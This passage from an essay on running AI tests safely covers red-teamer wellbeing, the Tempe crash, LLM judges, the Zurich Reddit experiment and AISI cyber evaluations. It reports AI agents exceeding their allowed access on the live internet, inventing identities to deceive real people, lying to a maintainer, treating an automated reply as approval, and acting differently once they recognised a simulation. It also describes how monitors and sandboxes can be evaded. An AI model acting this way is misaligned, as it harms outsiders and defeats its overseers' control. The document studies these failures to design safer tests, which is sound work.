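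Participants also valued the work. They said protecting others gave them a sense of agency, and 14 of them said 45 minutes was too short. Distress probably rose in most of the group, so some of those who wanted to continue were probably feeling worse. Testers therefore can't assume that people will stop when they need to.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that provoking harmful output carries risks that reading it does not. A content moderator looks at abuse that others have posted, while a red-teamer may have to think and write like the abuser. This can cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's morals.

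Their case relies mostly on analogies. Studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who had killed, even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. A red-teamer hurts nobody, so this is a distant comparison. A closer one is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

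This makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how much worse provoking is than reading, because everyone in the South Korean study did both. Researchers could separate the effects by having half of a group attack a chatbot while the other half only read and scored the resulting conversations. Not everyone finds the work upsetting. Pendse and colleagues note that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

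### Arrangements for observers

The evidence for common protective arrangements is mostly indirect, and none of the findings in this table comes from a trial of the arrangement itself.

| Arrangement | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on content | Show text instead of images or sound, and only as much as the verdict requires | People in the virtual-reality experiment showed less stress with text |
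| Rotation | Limit each person's exposure and alternate it with other work | Content moderators who see disturbing material more often report more distress |
| Right to skip or stop | Require no reason and keep paying | One of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants stopped early, but nobody measured whether this helped |
| Peer support | Let observers talk to others who have read the same material | Moderators' accounts of secrecy and lack of recognition suggest a need |
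| Paid recovery time | Schedule breaks within working hours and offer counselling | Kim and colleagues provided a break and counselling contacts, but did not test their effect |

Rotation and limits on content have the most support. Rotation spreads the exposure across more people without reducing the total hours. If a test produces 240 hours of disturbing reading, two people would each do 120 hours and twelve would each do 20. Rotation reduces the total harm only if harm builds up faster the longer one person is exposed, which seems likely but is not established.

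Letting readers skip conversations can distort the results. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and a reader finds 20 of them too upsetting to finish. If the tester drops those 20, the harm rate appears to be about 2% instead of 4%. The tester should pass skipped conversations to another reader and, if nobody wants to read them, count them separately.

Peer support needs the employer's cooperation because red-teamers often have to keep their findings confidential. A confidentiality agreement should let them discuss the material with colleagues and a counsellor.

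Choosing who reads the material involves a harder compromise. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Keeping group members away from the material would protect them, but testers might then miss faults that outsiders don't recognise. A tester could invite them for a few short sessions, tell them exactly what they may read, and give the routine scoring to others.

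### When the system writes for its observers

Cannell's panels of judges send nothing back to the simulated agents. This protects the test, but the judges are still exposed to what the agents write. An agent that suspects it is being watched can write to influence the judges, perhaps to win their sympathy or to make a bad action look reasonable.

A 2026 simulation may include an example. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations, where AI agents can use over 120 software tools, including some for writing and editing billboards. The company Emergence AI ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each, varying only the language models behind them. After about two weeks, the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were all still alive and had committed no recorded crimes, while those running on Gemini 3 Flash had committed 683. All the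 agents had died in two of the other towns.

Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports that an agent called Mira "began treating human operators as experimental subjects" and systematically tested whether billboard posts could manipulate what people thought. The account describes this in a single sentence and doesn't quote the posts, say who read them, or report any measurement of people's opinions or decisions. The company adds that it isn't making causal claims about the models.

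This is evidence that the company's staff saw posts they thought were aimed at people outside the simulation. It doesn't show that the posts influenced anybody. It also doesn't show whether Mira was pursuing a plan or producing the kind of text that often appears in stories about simulated beings. Akkil and colleagues say that the platform logs every action and that they have released log data, so other researchers may be able to check what Mira wrote and what happened next.

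A real test of influence would also have needed feedback. The agent, Mira, could post a message, but would have to see some reaction from the operators to learn whether it worked. The company doesn't describe a channel for this feedback, but if operators ever changed the simulated world in response to what they read, those changes could have served as one.

This suggests some precautions. Observers should change the test only according to rules written in advance, so that an agent can't learn from their reactions. Two people should score important conversations separately before discussing them. If an observer recommends giving the system more access, the decision should go to someone who has seen a record of the system's actions but none of its arguments. The tester should report any message addressed to the observers, whether or not it seems persuasive.

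### The Tempe crash

An observer can also fail without any influence from the system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

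| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
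| 1 | Continues towards the woman | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, but this operator had about one second. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone.

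The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The company had installed a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other.

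### Why vigilance falls

According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Checking the road takes constant effort, and on most trips nothing happens that makes the effort useful. An operator who looks away usually faces no consequences, so she learns to believe that looking away is safe.

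Suppose a system has a dangerous fault once every 1,000 hours. An operator who works four-hour shifts would see one about every 250 shifts, which would give her almost no practice and her supervisor almost no evidence of whether she was paying attention.

Improving the system can therefore reduce harm by less than expected. In another invented example, a system has a dangerous fault every 100 hours and the operator misses 10% of them, so she misses one every 1,000 hours on average. Engineers then make faults ten times rarer, but she becomes less attentive and misses half. She now misses one every 2,000 hours, so the test is only twice as safe.

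The same concern applies to safety pilots and to clinicians who supervise a medical chatbot, because a long run without an intervention may only mean that they missed a problem.

### Keeping a safety operator alert

After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. This is sensible protection against tiredness, but it wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and investigators ruled out fatigue.

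**Two operators.** Uber also brought back the second operator. If each of two people misses 30% of faults independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In practice, they may get bored at the same time or rely on each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

so the second person helps much less. Different tasks should make their lapses less likely to coincide. In Uber's new arrangement, the person in the driver's seat only watches the road and takes over when necessary, while the passenger records events and acts as a second monitor.

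**Attention checks.** The company installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. This addresses what went wrong in Tempe more directly. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. An alert then could have led a supervisor to end the trip. But the camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it, and constant monitoring may add to the strain of the job.

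**Planted faults.** A tester can insert faults to see whether the operator catches them. The NTSB doesn't discuss this as a remedy, although Uber had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators. Planting faults is easier with a chatbot. If real dangerous replies occur once in 1,000 conversations, adding 20 fake ones per 1,000 gives the observer something to find about every 50 conversations. The tester can also use the fake replies to measure her performance. If she catches 45 of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

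Planted faults have to resemble real ones, including subtle ones, or the observer will learn to spot the fakes instead. She should know in advance that the test contains some, and the tester must exclude them before calculating results. Planted faults shouldn't be more upsetting than necessary, and nobody should plant one where a wrong reaction could injure someone.

**Automatic stops.** Some failures leave too little time for even an attentive person to react. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its factory-fitted braking would have performed in 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a dummy, the braking also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

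Uber had suppressed its software's emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, which are a real danger on a road. In a simulation sandbox, a false alarm usually wastes only some computer time, so testers can make automatic stops much more sensitive. During AISI's cyber evaluation, for example, software could have halted each run at the first unexpected connection to an outside machine, and a person could then have decided whether to restart it.

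The case for an automatic stop is strongest when a program can recognise the danger and stopping is safe. The other measures are still needed for dangers that nobody has programmed the program to recognise.

### When a program does the scoring

Observers who score conversations can lose concentration too, and large tests produce more material than people can read. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) at MIT and other institutions created *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tests whether chatbots behave in ways that support or harm people's wellbeing. It uses 809 measures, such as whether a chatbot encourages excessive use. For each measure, a simulated user plays three scenarios with each of ten models, once as a teenager and once as an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than 4,000 hours,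 or about two years of full-time work.

A language model judges whether each conversation contains the behaviour in question. The researchers compared a sample of its judgements with those of human experts, and the model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two people each tossed a coin to choose between "yes" and "no", they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

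κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge chooses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a kappa of 0.667, so chance agreement must have been

Pₑ = (0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) ≈ 50%

The judge's agreement was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. With only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 50% if at least one side answers "yes" half the time.

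Dangerous replies are usually much rarer than that, and the same percentage of agreement can then be almost worthless. In this invented example, an expert and a judge each call 100 of 1,000 conversations harmful:

| | Expert says harmful | Expert says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge says harmful** | 17 | 83 |
| **Judge says harmless** | 83 | 817 |

The judge and the expert agree in 83.4% of cases, but chance alone would give 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%, so kappa is only about 0.08. The judge missed 83 of the 100 conversations that the expert considered harmful.

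Kappa can also be unstable when one verdict is very rare, because a few disagreements then change it a lot. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared an AI judge, Gemini-3-Flash, with people. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly below zero for two others, largely because those two were rare, according to the paper. A tester should therefore publish all four numbers in a table like this one, so readers can see how many harmful cases the judge missed.

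The experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, the average kappa between two experts was 0.43. The paper calls this the ceiling for an automated judge, but its judge reached 0.51 against the experts' majority verdict on part of the material. This can happen because a majority is more consistent than one expert, so the higher kappa doesn't by itself show that the judge is better than an expert.

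How a question is asked also affects agreement. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people judged whether AI responses were sycophantic, that is, whether they flattered the user or agreed too readily. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 for a score from 1 to 5. Part of that drop may come from the statistic, since standard kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Still, a stopping rule is safer if it depends on a clear yes-or-no question than if it depends on whether someone rates a reply 3 or 4.

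A common compromise is to run the judge on every conversation and have people read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful. The judge flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the harmless ones, for a total of 575. People read those and a random 500 of the 9,425 it didn't flag. If they find nothing harmful in the 500, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful, so the judge could still have missed about 57.

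People now read 1,075 conversations instead of 10,000, and about one in seven of the flagged ones is harmful, compared with one in 100 overall. This should help them stay alert. But they still read about 81 of the 100 harmful conversations, and in roughly a tenth of the time. Because the judge filters out mostly harmless conversations, a limit on an observer's exposure should count harmful conversations as well as hours.

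## Keeping the test away from people who never agreed to it

Researchers may deliberately enrol people in a test without telling them, or the system being tested may affect outsiders by accident, as when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. An ethics board can refuse to allow deliberate enrolment, but accidental contact never comes before a board, so the tester has to design the test to prevent it.

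### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, to test how often the comments changed the posters' minds. Neither the posters nor the forum's volunteer moderators knew about the experiment. Some comments included an invented life story, written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could fit the person.

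A university ethics committee approved the project after reviewing it in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but they weren't bound to do so. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the experiment broke its rules from the first post. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

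The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. The moderators asked the university to apologize and to block publication. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. In an early draft, the researchers had claimed that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but that result was never peer reviewed.

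The researchers argued that malicious users could already do the same thing in secret, so society needed to know how well it worked. They said that telling people would have made the study unfeasible. The posters had asked for opposing arguments, and a researcher had read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful.

The posters had asked people for arguments, but they hadn't agreed to an experiment with a machine. The researchers read the comments, which protected only against harms visible in the text. They couldn't know whether a poster was 15, or recovering from the kind of assault that the model claimed to have suffered. They also couldn't screen anyone, notice distress or let anyone leave. The experiment may also harm people who never received a reply, because readers who learn that one survivor's story was fake may be slower to believe the next one.

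The claim that secrecy was necessary is the most serious part of the defence, but it doesn't justify this much secrecy. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with posts from the same forum without replying to anyone there. That method can't show how the person who held the opinion would react. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their persuasion trials as live conversations with people who had consented to take part but didn't know whether their partner was human. The Zurich design was more realistic because people argued in their ordinary surroundings about opinions they had chosen to post, though the researchers couldn't even be sure that every poster was a person.

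### The institute's cyber evaluation

AISI did not intend its July 2026 evaluation to involve outsiders. The 122 runs covered seven models and two simulated networks, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open. In August, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

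The agent that pressed a maintainer to accept harmful code had apparently chosen its target by mistake. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report in which the agent finds a real software project online and seems to take it for part of the exercise. When somebody publicly warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial. The maintainer still refused the code, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

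*AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the conditions were "deliberately permissive", with safeguards removed and unrestricted internet access, and that it had found no evidence of an escape. "Deliberately permissive" is the institute's own phrase, and it is accurate. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet (OpenAI, 2026).

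Permissive conditions explain how the agent could reach the maintainer better than they explain why it lied. AISI found that in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Henrys's *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* reports the view of Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, who argued that the agent apparently knew it was deceiving a real person and that Anthropic therefore understood its models less well than it thought. AISI is less sure what the agent believed. By the end of August, Anthropic had moved closer to its critics. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to poor containment and partly to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

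A few days before the institute's report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet. Other kinds of tests have also affected outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

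### What open conditions are worth

Testers have good reason to allow internet access, because a capable attacker can use it to look things up, download tools and write to people. A model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. AISI's test with open internet access also uncovered behaviour that nobody had been looking for. The institute had never before seen a model direct such deception at a real person without prompting.

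But an open test puts the risk on people who get almost nothing from it. The maintainer gained only the small benefit that everyone gets from safer AI.

A low rate of contact per run does little to protect people who never agreed to the test, because testers repeat these evaluations so often. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in.

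The tester can reduce the conflict by asking which part of the outside world her claim requires. AISI gave agents internet access mainly so that they could download tools, which doesn't involve writing to strangers. To test whether a system can deceive people, she does need people, but they should be consenting participants. The conflict remains in full only when the claim is about people who don't know that a test exists. She should give up that claim unless an ethics board accepts a plan for protecting them.

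### Keeping contact inside the sandbox

The first arrangement is to put simulated people inside the sandbox, so that an agent looking for someone to deceive finds one of them instead of a real person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, without involving any live system. The model invented identities and deceived simulated developers, and in 29.2% of its runs it completed an attack on software outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

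A simulation is less realistic, so the agent may notice that it is in one. The institute names this as the main limitation of its results. Anthropic had the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. According to Anthropic's later assessment, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Simulated developers also can't show whether a real maintainer would be fooled. Consenting software developers could play the part, though they would probably be more suspicious than usual.

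The second arrangement is to allow no outside contact by default. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to permit only the connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. In a sealed environment, the agent can't get current information or use any tool that the testers didn't think to supply. Testers can add copies of websites and software, but these go out of date, and gaps in them may reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation.

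Even a demanding test can leave out real users. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gained control in every completed run on a simulated company network. AISI built the network with no real users and no security staff to respond. The result is strong evidence of technical skill, but it doesn't show whether the model could get past an alert employee.

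When a test needs something from outside, the tester can list the sites and people the agent may contact and what it may do with each. A few software download sites might have been enough for the institute's test. The list limits the test to routes the tester has thought of, so it will miss an attack that depends on an unexpected one. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Its own prompts had made a false claim of this kind, which may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

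Instructions aren't enough, however. When the institute told GPT-6 Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside them. The network therefore has to block access to anything not on the list.

Live review catches what the list lets through. Software holds every message or upload addressed to an outsider until a person approves it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent tries to send ten such messages and each waits 15 minutes for a decision. In a run of 34 hours, about the length of the institute's most serious run, the review adds two and a half hours, or about 7%. Review makes the test less realistic mainly because the agent may notice the delays and change its behaviour, and because rejecting a message ends a line of action whose outcome the tester wanted to see. Reviewers also have to be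 available whenever the agent is running, which may include weekends (the institute's trouble began on Saturday 25 July).

The reviewer should judge the message and its destination without reading the agent's justification. Anthropic's tests showed that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. An automatic reply cannot replace a reviewer. GPT-6 Astra often requested permission to attack, received an automated message to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

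### Telling those affected, and the public

If contact happens anyway, someone has to tell the people affected. Before the run, the tester should name the person who will do this and give her access to the logs and the authority to contact outsiders without waiting for the publicity department. She should explain to those affected what the system did, what information it took, what they need to check or change, and whom to ask for help. Because this happens after the contact, it barely reduces the test's realism, although the tester may have to stop the run early.

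Outsiders can't be relied on to notice that a test has affected them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found only in August. To notify outsiders reliably, testers therefore need to record every outgoing connection and check the records soon after each run.

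Public reporting helps other testers avoid the same mistake. AISI's later simulation drew on earlier incidents, and the institute considers such information valuable for assessing models. But future models may learn from a published report what this kind of test looks like, and detailed methods could help an attacker. A report can describe the harm, the cause and the repairs while leaving out the methods and the names of those affected. Anthropic at first withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

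### A checklist before the run

A reviewer who isn't on the test team can ask these questions before the first run. The right-hand column applies them to the institute's July test as AISI and OpenAI reported it.

| Question | The institute's test |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the claim require contact with outsiders? | No. The agents needed tools, and the actions against outsiders weren't necessary for the task. |
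| 2. Is outside contact off by default, and has someone tried to get past the block? | No. The institute left the internet open on purpose. |
| 3. Is there a written list of permitted contacts, and does the network enforce it? | In part. The prompt named targets inside and outside the exercise but gave no rules for using the internet. |
| 4. Can the system complete the task within those limits? | Not always. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not. |
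| 5. Could the system confuse anything in the exercise with a real person, company or project? | Yes. One agent apparently did. |
| 6. Will a person approve each message to an outsider before it goes? | No. |
| 7. Will someone watching the test be able to stop it at any hour? | No. Nobody was watching the runs live. |
| 8. Has the tester named a person to inform those affected? | The reports name nobody, but the institute worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to notify users and contacted other affected parties. |
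| 9. Has the tester agreed to report incidents publicly? | The reports mention no prior agreement, but the institute published an account within about a week. |

A reviewer should hold the test if the answer to question 1 is no and the system can still reach outsiders. If the answer is yes, those outsiders need to become participants, with consent and ethics review, before the test starts. The institute's test would have failed at question 1.

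That judgement was made with hindsight. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it was common practice, but the institute admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

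The sixth of the nine questions might have made the most difference to the maintainer. Even with the faulty prompts, the open internet and the mistaken target, a reviewer who read the first message could still have stopped it before it reached anyone.
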